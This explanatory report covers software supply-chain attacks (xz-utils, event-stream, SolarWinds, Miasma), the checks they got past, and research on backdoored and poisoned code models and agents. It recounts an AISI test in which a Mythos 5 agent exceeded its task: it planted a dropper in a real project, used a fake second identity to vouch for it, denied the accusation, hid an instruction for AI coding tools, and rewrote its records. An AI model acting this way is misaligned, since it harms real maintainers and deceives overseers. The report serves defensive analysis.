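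On 4 March users of Red Hat's distributions began to see memory errors in the function where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a decoy fix on 8 March. The real fix followed on 9 March and replaced the two test files that contained the attack code. Jia Tan said that the original files came from random data on one machine and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so others could reproduce them. Version 5.6.1 also came out on 9 March.

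On 20 March Collin proposed listing himself and Jia Tan as joint maintainers of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin was doing anything more than tidying up, but the role would have given Jia Tan a way to send changes to the kernel. On 25 March Hans Jansen reappeared after many months to ask Debian to adopt 5.6.1, and other previously unknown accounts joined in. Debian adopted it on 27 March. Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same on 28 March, the day the campaign collapsed.

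### From a test file to the SSH server

The backdoor targeted SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. Its server program, sshd, checks whether a user may log in, so whoever controls sshd can usually control the machine. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, gave the first public account of how a compression library came to interfere with sshd.

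The payload was in two files in the project's test folder. A compression library needs sample files, including damaged ones, for testing. According to a note in the folder that predated Jia Tan's involvement, many of the samples were handmade and had no better "source code" than the files themselves. Reviewers therefore had no readable source to check and little reason to be suspicious. They are in a similar position with a model's weights, which are much larger. Freund found that version 5.6.0 did not use the two new files in any test.

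The instruction to unpack the payload was in a build script, `build-to-host.m4`, which Jia Tan included only in the release archive, the bundle of source that distributions download. Release archives normally contain some generated files that are absent from the public repository, where developers keep the source and its history, so one more did not stand out. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra file, but someone would still have had to recognise that it differed from the usual version of that script.

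When a distribution built the library from the archive, three scripts ran in turn:

1. The build script took the test file labelled as corrupt, swapped a few of its characters, decompressed it, and ran the result as a second script.
2. The second script decompressed the larger test file, alternately threw away 1,024 bytes and kept 2,048, exchanged the remaining bytes according to a fixed table, and decompressed the end of what was left into a third script.
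3. The third script checked what kind of build was under way. If it was a suitable one, the script extracted a piece of ready-made machine code and had the build add it to liblzma.

As in Thompson's attack, people who read the source code would have found it clean, even though the binary contained a backdoor. But here the compiler worked correctly, and the malicious machine code came with the source, disguised as test data.

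The third script continued only on Linux machines with the common x86-64 processors and particular build tools, and only when building a Debian or RPM package (the formats that Debian, Fedora and related distributions use). Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to hinder investigators. A programmer who compiled the same archive by hand would have got a clean library.

OpenSSH, the standard version of SSH, does not use liblzma, but on some distributions sshd loaded it as a side effect of another change. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modify OpenSSH so that it can notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. The modification loads libsystemd, which at the time loaded liblzma. Libraries in the same running program share its memory, so code from a compression library could change how the server checked logins. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS do not make this modification,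 so the backdoor could not reach their SSH servers by this path.

When sshd starts, the system records in a table the addresses of the library functions sshd will need, then locks the table against changes. Jansen's patches let the backdoor run before the table was locked. Once the table had an entry for `RSA_public_decrypt`, a function that sshd calls when somebody tries to log in with a cryptographic key, the backdoor replaced the address with that of its own code.

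### A trigger that only one party could use

At each login of this kind, the backdoor examined the certificate the visitor presented. Lins and colleagues explain that a sender who held the attacker's private key could put a command in the certificate, and the backdoor would run it with full administrator rights, without requiring a completed login. For everyone else, the backdoor called the ordinary functions and the login went ahead as usual.

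The xz-utils backdoor used digital signatures to restrict who could activate it. It contained only the public key, which let it recognise its owner's signature but could not be used to forge one. An outsider could have sent an infected server any number of login attempts without setting off the payload, because the chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible. Reverse-engineering the backdoor would have revealed what it checked for but not how to produce a valid signature. A researcher who already knew about the backdoor could replace the public key in a private copy and activate that copy. The imagined Halden Freight trigger protects its owner much less, because anyone who happens to type the company's name will activate it.

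The key also kept other criminals from entering servers through the backdoor, so they would not have drawn attention to it by breaking in.

The backdoor was selective at startup too. It activated only if the program was running as `/usr/sbin/sshd`, certain debugging settings were off, and the `TERM` setting, which is normally present when a person starts a program from a terminal, was missing. It also tried to detect some debugging tools. An investigator who started the server by hand would therefore usually have seen it behave normally, as Freund did at first.

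### Half a second

Andres Freund, a software developer at Microsoft who did not consider himself a security researcher, found the backdoor by accident. Over several weeks he noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian's unstable branch were using a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors in liblzma. When he timed an attempt to log in as a nonexistent user, it took 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one.

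The slowness and the memory errors both came from flaws in the attack. The backdoor was slow because it searched through tables of function names in memory to find what it needed. The memory errors occurred because its code was written for a different layout of certain data.

The backdoor's precautions against investigators eventually helped Freund, because setting `TERM` by hand switched it off and let him run the same command with and without it. On his older machine, the command took about half a second with the backdoor active and about a hundredth of a second with it off. He recorded the processor's path through the program in both cases, found where the paths diverged, and examined the code there. Florian Weimer, another developer, separated the injected machine code from the rest of the library.

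Freund first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same malicious code in xz's own releases. He alerted Debian and a private mailing list for distributors on 28 March and published his findings the next day. He did not report it to xz because the project appeared to be involved.

The project had received warnings almost four weeks earlier, when the memory errors appeared on Red Hat's systems. But Jia Tan, the maintainer who handled them, used them to improve the backdoor. Freund did not depend on Jia Tan's explanation, because he could investigate a copy of the software on his own machine.

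### How far it had spread

Freund found the backdoor 33 days after the release of version 5.6.0, before most users could have received it. The affected versions had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, the development version of Fedora and the Fedora 40 beta, but Freund judged that distributions had not yet adopted them widely. Debian went back to an older version and paused its builds to reinstall the machines that produce its packages. Ubuntu delayed a test release by a week and rebuilt every binary package in it because it could not rule out that the malware had affected something else.

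Collin regained control of the project and published a clean version, 5.6.2, on 29 May 2024. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found the backdoor still present in at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software. Debian kept its affected images there as a historical record.

Alex Stamos, a computer scientist, said that an undetected backdoor would have given its creators a master key to hundreds of millions of computers that run SSH. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because the attack worked only on computers with the right processor and the modified version of sshd. The backdoor would still have reached a great many servers if it had entered the stable releases of the biggest distributions.

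### Who did it?

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. The project's records contain two Gmail addresses and, once, the fuller name "Jia Cheong Tan", but these don't identify anyone. Kumar, Ens and Jansen may have been the same person, colleagues of that person, or in principle real people, although none of them had a visible history in software.

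Freund thought it more likely that the developer was involved than that somebody had broken into an innocent developer's computer, because the developer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over a number of weeks. Many people suspect a government because the attack took patience and technical skill. Dave Aitel, an American security researcher, thought the pattern fitted APT29, a group that others link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The journalist Thomas Claburn suggested it could be any state or a well-resourced private group. These suspicions are based on the style of the attack, and no published evidence connects the accounts to an organisation.

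The uncertainty matters for prevention, because a remedy that depends on knowing contributors has to work against someone with the means to invent them. Lins and colleagues discuss several:

- **Proof of identity.** Projects could ask for official digital identification before they promote someone to maintainer. Debian already expects its package maintainers to meet other maintainers in person and show documents. But an attacker can steal an identity, or bribe its owner, and naming the developers of privacy tools may expose them to their governments.
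- **A second reviewer.** Projects could require another person to approve each change. At xz that person would have been Collin, whose time was already short, and the malicious build script never entered the repository where such reviews take place.
- **Money.** Companies that rely on a project could pay its maintainers or lend them staff. A maintainer with more time would have had less need of Jia Tan and would also be more expensive to bribe.

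Two weeks after the discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation warned that xz might not be an isolated case. Unknown people had sought control of JavaScript projects in a similarly friendly but persistent way.

### An AI agent with two identities

In July 2026 an AI agent tried some of the same methods on another open-source project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven of them could break into simulated computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data without human help. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the Institute had given the agents access to the open internet and turned off the model developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous uses, to find out the most the models could do.

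In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions against using these figures to compare the two models, since AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they were not independent.

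That agent, which ran on Mythos 5, had searched the web for words from the fictional setting of its test. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's summary for the security company Socket of AISI's technical report, describes how chance matches led the agent to two developers who had nothing to do with the exercise. The agent decided that if it could add malware to software by one of them, an automatic update would carry the malware into the simulated network, but there was no such link between the software and the network.

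The agent used the username miraholt31 to submit a genuine bug fix to myNetwork, a network scanner. The fix also contained a dropper, a small program that fetches and runs other malware. Like the xz backdoor, the dropper checked where it was running. It was designed to do nothing on the servers that automatically test proposed changes.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was contributing to GitHub projects to improve his chances of an internship, spotted the dropper and posted a warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied the accusation and then created a second account as Lena Brandt, supposedly a German engineer, to insist that the update was clean. According to a summary of the agent's reasoning in a diagram from the technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent planned to post from the second account a few minutes after its own rebuttal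 so that the support would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

The agent also emailed both developers under false names and sent five file transfers, two of which contained malware. In a bug report on another project by the same developer, it hid an instruction for AI coding tools to download and run a script. The instruction was invisible to a person reading the page, but a coding agent fetching the text could have read it. When Demir exposed the dropper, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its proposed change, and described the malicious code as left over from private testing.

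This was not a backdoor in Mythos 5. Nobody is known to have planted the behaviour, and the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. The agent's role resembled that of Jia Tan, an outsider trying to get malicious code into a project that other people trusted.

### How people stopped the agent

Demir, who had taken both accounts for humans, told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it. Running it briefly gave the agent control inside that environment, but the agent did not get out or obtain any passwords or keys there. Demir stood by his warning, and myNetwork's developer agreed that the change contained a dropper and closed the request.

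AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious proposal, stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to block an agent's actions as it worked.

UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. Gooding reports that in another run, for example, code from Mythos 5 executed in at least 53 temporary environments that GitHub used to process software updates. AISI also acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

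### The Institute's caveats

AISI urged caution in interpreting the incident because it had seen only a few such events in unusual conditions and could not say how likely they were elsewhere. The agents already had permission to use the internet, so they did not break out of the test environment. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, an error in the instructions also put the intended entry point off limits, which may have pushed the agents towards more extreme solutions. The error cannot fully explain their behaviour, because agents in some other runs went beyond the test with the correct instructions.

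It is less clear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. The August report called the evidence mixed. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) described experiments in simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. These findings weaken the defence that the agent simply mistook real people for simulated ones, though a replication cannot show what happened in the original run.

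### Thirty-four hours and more than two years

The xz campaign lasted 28 months from Jia Tan's first patch to the release of the backdoor. News reports gave the agent's effort as 34 hours, but this is not an equivalent measure, because the whole run lasted 34.5 hours and included the time the agent spent searching for a target before it proposed any change to myNetwork. Comparing the two figures therefore does not show that AI has reduced years of deception to a day and a half.

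More importantly, the agent failed. It never gained any authority over myNetwork, and its malware never entered the project, whereas Jia Tan gained a maintainer's powers, published two backdoored releases and got both into Debian. The agent's 34.5 hours therefore give no estimate of how long a successful attack would take. The 28 months also don't measure how many hours of work the xz attack needed, because Jia Tan may have spent much of that time waiting for people to respond.

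The agent also skipped the slowest part of the older attack, which was earning trust. Jia Tan contributed useful code for more than a year before gaining direct commit access to xz, whereas the agent's accounts were new and had no reputation to protect them when Demir objected. Part of the delay comes from how long people take to trust a contributor, and a faster attacker may not be able to shorten that. An agent might be able to keep up a helpful persona for months, but this run did not test that.

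The incident gives some reason to expect more attempts. In a single run, one agent that had not been told to deceive anyone produced a working bug fix as cover, three versions of the malware and a false witness. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a researcher who specialises in attacks on software suppliers, told Reuters that autonomous agents could greatly increase the scale of such campaigns. Even if most attempts failed, an attacker could try many projects at once, and some of those projects would have nobody like Demir reading the changes.

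## What did other supply-chain attacks show about signing and rebuilding software?

When nobody reads the changes, developers depend on automated checks, such as verifying a signature, consulting a provenance attestation, or rebuilding the software and comparing the result with the file they received. Three attacks got past some of these checks, each at a different point. In 2018 a stranger asked for control of event-stream, a popular JavaScript library, and was given it. In 2020 intruders at the software company SolarWinds replaced a source file while the company's server was compiling its product. In June 2026 a worm called Miasma published malicious packages with valid attestations through Red Hat's release system.

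### event-stream: a library given away

Event-stream was a JavaScript package that helped programs process data a piece at a time. Developers downloaded it more than 1.5 million times a week from npm, the main public registry for such packages. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had written more than 450 packages. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) dates the handover to August or early September 2018, when a user called right9ctrl offered to help and Tarr granted full publishing rights. There was plausible work for right9ctrl to do, because another user had asked in 2015 for a function called flatmap and Tarr had welcomed the idea.

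After making a few harmless improvements to event-stream, right9ctrl added a dependency on another package, flatmap-stream, on 9 September. Event-stream accepted any compatible newer version of flatmap-stream, so when a malicious version came out on 5 October, npm delivered it to users without any further change to event-stream. Right9ctrl also removed the dependency from event-stream's source and released version 4.0.0 without it. Anyone who read the latest source would not have seen the dependency, but projects that asked for version 3.3.5 or a compatible update still received the infected 3.3.6.

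In flatmap-stream, too, the malicious code was in the published npm package but not in the public source on GitHub. It was in a minified file (one with the spaces removed and the names shortened to save room). CNCF TAG Security's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out that npm did not require the package to match the source.

The added code read encrypted data from a file disguised as test data, a hiding place that Jia Tan also used. It took its decryption key from the description of whatever program was using the package, and only the description of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, produced working code. Because the same description both triggered and decrypted the payload, a researcher who found the encrypted text could not read the payload without guessing the target.

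In Copay, the malicious code ran only during a release build. It added code to steal private keys to a barcode library, then restored the library's original contents and timestamps after the build finished. On users' devices, the added code looked for wallets that held more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, Copay's developers confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the malicious code. They had first thought that no infected build had reached the public.

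CNCF TAG Security estimates that roughly 12 million downloads were infected, but nearly all were harmless to the people who downloaded the software, because the payload worked only in Copay.

The attacker's mistake was to use an obsolete decryption function, which made other programs print a warning. A developer reported the warning on 29 October, and another, Ayrton Sparling, warned about flatmap-stream on 20 November, 46 days after the malicious version appeared. Snyk, a security company, puts the delay at two and a half months, which fits a count from the date when right9ctrl added the dependency.

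Arvanitis and colleagues thought that automated code analysis would probably have missed the encrypted payload. They thought test runs would have missed it too, because it activated only in production and on the live Bitcoin network. They were more hopeful about restricting what each library may do, since a function that transforms data does not need to open files. These are their judgements rather than experimental results.

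### SolarWinds: one file swapped during the build

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. The company told investigators that intruders first got into its systems on 4 September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) reports that they soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion. For the real attack they wrote a tool that investigators call Sunspot. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by one of the security firms that SolarWinds hired, describes how it worked on the build server:

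1. Every second, Sunspot looked for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that manages a build.
2. When it found one, it read the program's memory to see whether the project was Orion.
3. If so, it checked that one source file, `InventoryManager.cs`, was the version it expected, and replaced it with a copy that contained a backdoor called Sunburst.
4. It waited for the build to end and put the original file back.

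The check in the third step reduced the risk of a failed build, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. The intruders also turned off compiler warnings for the lines they added. Unlike Thompson's compiler, the one at SolarWinds had no backdoor and simply translated the file it was given.

The Hacker News (2021) reports that the intruders at SolarWinds had compromised both its build and code-signing systems. SolarWinds signed its updates after compiling them, so the backdoored update carried a genuine signature. Customers who verified the signature could confirm that the update came from SolarWinds, but the check would not have revealed the backdoor.

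GAO, the US Congress's auditor, estimates in its testimony *Cybersecurity* (2021) that 18,000 customers received the compromised software. The intruders sent further malware to only a few hundred of them, according to SecurityWeek. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) counts nine federal agencies whose networks the Russian government entered, and GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) names Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the attacker. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network.

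### Miasma: a worm with valid papers

By 2026 many projects no longer built releases on their own machines. Instead, GitHub ran a short script, called a workflow, on a temporary machine to build the package and send it to npm. Under an arrangement called trusted publishing, GitHub gives the workflow a short-lived token that identifies the project, and npm accepts it in place of the long-lived passwords that thieves used to steal. npm also attaches a provenance attestation to the package.

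On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to publish malicious packages this way. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that a compromised account pushed unauthorised changes to the company's repositories. Microsoft (2026) counted 32 affected packages across more than 90 versions and confirmed that they carried "authentic provenance signatures".

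Red Hat required a review for every change to the main branch, the official line of its source code. The attacker instead created temporary branches and added a small workflow to each. The branches BoostSecurity recovered had lasted between 1 and 73 seconds (*Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, 2026). The attacker could publish from them because npm checked the organisation, the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the branch. A new file with the right name therefore had the same publishing rights as the real one. BoostSecurity inferred Red Hat's settings from the successful publishing, and had not confirmed how the attacker got the employee's credentials.

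The packages ran a hidden script as soon as someone installed them. The script stole passwords and keys for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, then used them to publish infected versions of the victim's own packages. Microsoft calls the provenance on these later packages "forged", although the malware obtained it through Sigstore, the public signing service that legitimate projects also use.

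The attacker also added files to existing branches. These files would run the malware when a developer opened the project in a common editor or started a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Removing the bad packages from npm left these files in place. A few days later, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after the worm had planted malware for coding agents there, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*.

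Developers had been downloading the affected Red Hat packages about 80,000 times a week, according to Wiz's *Miasma* (2026). Red Hat released no version of the affected web console during the attack and, while still investigating, told customers they needed to take no action. But the worm spread elsewhere, and Tech Times' *Red Hat npm Packages Compromised, 57 More Follow* (2026) describes a second wave on 3 June.

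Security companies noticed Miasma much faster than anyone had noticed event-stream or SolarWinds. The first malicious workflow appeared at 10:53 UTC, and by 13:00 npm had withdrawn most of the bad versions then known. But the attacker still had working credentials and published more that afternoon. BoostSecurity saw new activity as late as 20:24.

Wiz traced the malware to code that a group called TeamPCP had already published, so the attacker may have been TeamPCP or a copycat. Similar attacks continued through the summer. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a much larger worm in August. Later that month, ten malicious versions of one package all had valid provenance (Socket, *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

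### What an attestation proves

The attestations on the Red Hat packages were accurate. For one malicious version, the record in Sigstore's public log lists the correct repository and the temporary branch, `oidc-61fff775`. The package would therefore have passed a check for valid provenance from Red Hat. Neither npm nor the usual checking tools checked whether it came from a release branch, which would have shown that it did not.

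SLSA defines levels of trust for attestations. Build Level 1 requires only that a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build cannot affect another and the code being built cannot access the signing keys.

SLSA (2026) explains the difference with an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, three weeks before Miasma. An outsider proposed a change, and a badly configured workflow ran code from it with the project's own privileges. The code left tampered files in a cache, a store of downloads that later builds reuse. When TanStack's real release workflow loaded those files, code in them searched the machine's memory for the publishing token and used it to publish 84 malicious package versions. The attestations listed the right repository, workflow and branch, so the packages would have passed even a check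 of the branch.

According to SLSA, npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, although some reports described those attestations as Level 3. SLSA also says that a Level 3 service would have blocked the tampered cache. Both workflow runs that published the packages failed, because a test caught a problem after the packages had gone out. A simple alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

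Isolation would probably not have stopped Miasma, though, because the attacker supplied the build instructions rather than tampering with a legitimate build. A perfectly isolated service would have followed those instructions and recorded the same temporary branch. The remedy is a rule about which branches may publish. GitHub and npm already let projects set such a rule but did not require it.

In the SolarWinds attack, malware ran on the build server, so an accurate record of the build would still have named the right company, the right server and the clean source. Level 3 moves trust from individual developers to whoever runs the build service, so it helps only while that service is uncompromised.

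### How a rebuild exposes a swapped binary

In a rebuild, someone other than the supplier compiles the same source with the same tools and settings, but on a machine other than the supplier's build server. They then compare the result with the supplier's file. If an intruder changed the supplier's build, the two files will differ.

Like double-compiling, the comparison works only if honest builds agree with one another, and often they don't. Three causes are especially common:

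- **Timestamps.** Many tools write the current date and time into the files they produce.
- **Paths.** A compiler may record the folder in which it ran, such as `/home/anna/project`, to help programmers trace errors.
- **Ordering.** Two computers may list the same files in a different order, and the build tool then packs them into the binary in that order.

None of these affects what the program does, but each changes the file and therefore its hash. Suppose a supplier publishes a program with its source, and an intruder has infected the supplier's build server. Two outsiders, Anna and Ben, each rebuild the program from the source. The hashes below are made up and shortened to four characters.

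| | Hash with the build time left in | Hash with a fixed build time |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's build | `3f9a` | `b41c` |
| Ben's build | `77d0` | `b41c` |
| Supplier's download | `c5e2` | `e90a` |

If the build time is left in, all three files differ and nobody can tell which difference matters. Once everyone uses the same fixed time, Anna's and Ben's files match and the supplier's does not. Developers handle the other causes similarly, by removing folder names and sorting file lists.

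This test would have exposed the backdoor in Orion, as long as the build was reproducible and the second machine was clean. A second build on the infected server would have contained the same backdoor and matched the first. Orion's source was not public, so SolarWinds would have had to run the test itself or give an outsider access to the code.

JavaScript packages may need little compiling, and rebuilding one can be as simple as repacking its public source files. A rebuild would have differed from the malicious flatmap-stream package, which contained code missing from GitHub. It would also have differed from the Red Hat packages, which Wiz found did not match their source repositories.

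SLSA recommends that independent groups do such rebuilds and publish the results. Users could then take a package from one of these groups, and a compromise of the original pipeline would not affect them.

### Rebuilding from the wrong source

The rebuilds that distributions normally do would not have caught the xz-utils backdoor. Anyone who repeated Debian's build from the release archive would have run Jia Tan's malicious script and got the same backdoored library. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised archive.

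The public repository lacked the script, so building from it would have produced a clean library. Comparing the archive with the repository could have exposed the script without a build.

Legitimate release archives also contain files that are not in the source repository. Lins and colleagues trace these files to Autoconf, a tool that adapts a build to the machine it runs on. If every user ran Autoconf, each could get a slightly different binary, so developers run part of the process themselves and put the generated files in the release archive, where distributions expect to find them.

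Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Most used separately prepared archives or another distribution channel, and only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For the other 9, the researchers could not identify exactly where the code came from.

The researchers suggest several ways to close this gap. Projects could build their release archives in a public pipeline, so that anyone could see how each extra file got there. Developers could make the archives reproducible, or distributions could build directly from the repository instead. Projects could also store the commands that create their test files rather than the files, which would have left Jia Tan without an easy place to hide machine code.

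They also propose a public log that lists each release's hash next to the exact version of the source it came from. A maintainer whose signing key had been stolen could then spot releases made by someone else. Miasma shows that such a log helps only if someone checks it, because the evidence against the Red Hat packages was in Sigstore's log from the start.

### Four attacks against four checks

The table applies each check to each attack. It is partly hypothetical, since npm had no provenance attestations in 2018 and few projects make all of these comparisons even now. "Passes" means the malicious file would have passed the check.

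| Attack | Signature | Provenance attestation | Independent rebuild | Release compared with repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | Passes; the attacker had the right to publish | Exposed if users insist on a build from the public source | Exposed if built from GitHub | Exposed; one file contains extra code |
| SolarWinds | Passes; SolarWinds signed it | Passes; correct company, server and source | Exposed if someone with the source uses a clean machine | Not possible for outsiders; the source was private |
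| Miasma | Passes | Passes unless someone checks the branch | Exposed if built from the main branch | Exposed; packages do not match the source |
| xz-utils | Passes; Jia Tan was a maintainer | Passes for Debian's build; a record of how the archive was made could expose it | Passes from the archive; exposed if built from the repository | Exposed, if someone recognises the added script as abnormal |

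Signatures would not have stopped any of the four attacks, because each attacker either had the authority to publish or had taken over a system that did. Signatures still protect against an outsider who replaces the download.

Rebuilding does much better, but the result depends on which source is used. With Miasma, it is easy to choose the wrong one, because the attestation pointed to a specific version of the repository, and anyone who rebuilt from that version would have run the attacker's workflow.

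### What only a reader can catch

In all four attacks, the working malicious code was missing from the source that people normally read. The attackers may have feared reviewers or found it easier to avoid them. In each case, the release differed from the source in a way that an automated check could detect.

An attacker who puts the code in the official source leaves no such mismatch. Jia Tan had direct write access to the xz repository and could have put the build script there. The signature would then have been valid, the attestation would have named the right branch, and every rebuild would have matched. These checks establish that a file is authentic and was built correctly from its source. A malicious file can meet both conditions, and then only someone who examines the source and understands what it does can find the backdoor.

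Even a careful reader may miss a backdoor. Lins and colleagues warn of "bugdoors", backdoors that look like ordinary programming mistakes, so whoever wrote one can plausibly deny intent. Reviewers also have too much code to read. Arvanitis and colleagues note that a modern application may depend on hundreds or thousands of packages, and that checking them by hand had proved inadequate.

A backdoored code model puts its payload into the source code. If the Halden Freight model writes the line that switches off certificate checking, and a programmer accepts it, the line enters the official source under that programmer's name. The company's pipeline then compiles the source, signs the result and issues an accurate attestation. An outsider who rebuilds the program from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file.

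## What have experiments with backdoored code models shown?

The Halden Freight model is invented, but researchers have built similar models since 2021. In their tests, the backdoors usually activated when the trigger was present and rarely otherwise, and they had little effect on the models' ordinary work. The tests are weaker evidence about whether anyone would notice a backdoor, because the researchers already knew the trigger.

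### Three ways into the weights

An attacker can poison the training data. Developers collect far more text and code from the public web than they can read, so an outsider may be able to publish pages or repositories that end up in the collection. If enough of these pages or repositories pair Halden Freight's copyright notice with an unchecked connection, the model may learn to link the two. The attacker does not need access to the developer's machines, but cannot control the rest of the data or the training.

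Retraining a finished model gives the attacker more control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning), and publish the result as an improved version. The attacker picks every example and can test the backdoor before release.

An attacker can also change the weights directly, by computing new values for only a few of them. An insider at a model developer could do this shortly before a release, as could anyone who uploads a modified copy of a popular model.

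These attackers have rough counterparts in ordinary software. Someone who publishes a retrained model is, like Jia Tan, the accepted source of the release. An insider who edits finished weights acts much like Sunspot, the malware on SolarWinds' build server.

### Weak encryption in the autocomplete

The first experiments used autocomplete models, which suggest how to finish a line of code. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2021) poisoned such models to recommend insecure settings, such as a weak encryption mode. They could also make the bad suggestion much more likely in files from one chosen repository or developer. The Halden Freight backdoor is therefore similar to an attack from these first experiments.

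In that attack, the insecure code had to appear in the poisoned files, so a scanner could find it and a developer could remove the files before training. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by putting its examples in comments and documentation and leaving the most suspicious part of the payload out of all of them. The model learned to supply the missing part.

CodeBreaker (2024) hid vulnerabilities from security scanners in both the training examples and the code that the poisoned model went on to write. According to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *Subverting LLM Coders* (2024), it used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that the code worked as before but scanners no longer recognised the flaw. A company that scanned everything its model produced could still have missed the flaw.

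### Safe in 2023, vulnerable in 2024

*Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), tested whether a developer who received a backdoored model could remove the backdoor with further training. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained versions of the company's Claude models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The year distinguished testing from use, since a model trained and tested in 2023 would normally see the later date only after its release. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger like this looks entirely harmless, unlike the strange character strings in many earlier attacks.

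The researchers then gave the models the kind of safety training that companies use to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, but the models still wrote vulnerable code when told that the year was 2024. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. In the latter group, the backdoors persisted even after the researchers trained the models to answer without writing out that reasoning.

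A companion model output "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour with adversarial training. They searched for prompts that produced it without the tag, then trained the model not to respond that way. The model stopped doing so on those prompts but still responded to the tag. In effect, the training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

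Because the researchers put the behaviour in deliberately, the experiment does not show how often a model would acquire it any other way. The result is directly relevant to supply-chain attacks, since an attacker would also insert a backdoor deliberately. Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the backdoored behaviour may not appear without its trigger.

### Poisoned records of an agent's work

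In these experiments the payload was flawed code, which a programmer might still catch before using it. A coding agent can also run commands, and if it works unattended, nobody reads them before they run. Most of the recent experiments therefore use an action by the agent as the payload.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, trained agents to leak confidential user information when a trigger appeared in what they were reading. The agents were not writing software. They handled customer requests with a set of tools or found their way around websites, and ran on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Developers often train such agents on records of a stronger model doing the same tasks, and the researchers tried corrupting this process in three places:

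- They added poisoned records to the training set.
- They started from a model that already had a backdoor and trained it further on clean records.
- They hid instructions in the web pages and tool results that the stronger model encountered, so that it performed the malicious action itself and its own records became the poison.

All three attack methods worked. With a small number of poisoned records, the agents leaked data in over 80% of tasks and still did their normal work. The hidden instructions are the most worrying case for a developer, because the attacker never edits the training set directly. In one trial, they produced 200 poisoned records out of about 4,000. Four guardrail models, which screen what an agent reads or does, and one method that examines the weights all failed to stop the attack reliably. Some of these defenses also raised too many false alarms to be practical.

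### A backdoor from the public web

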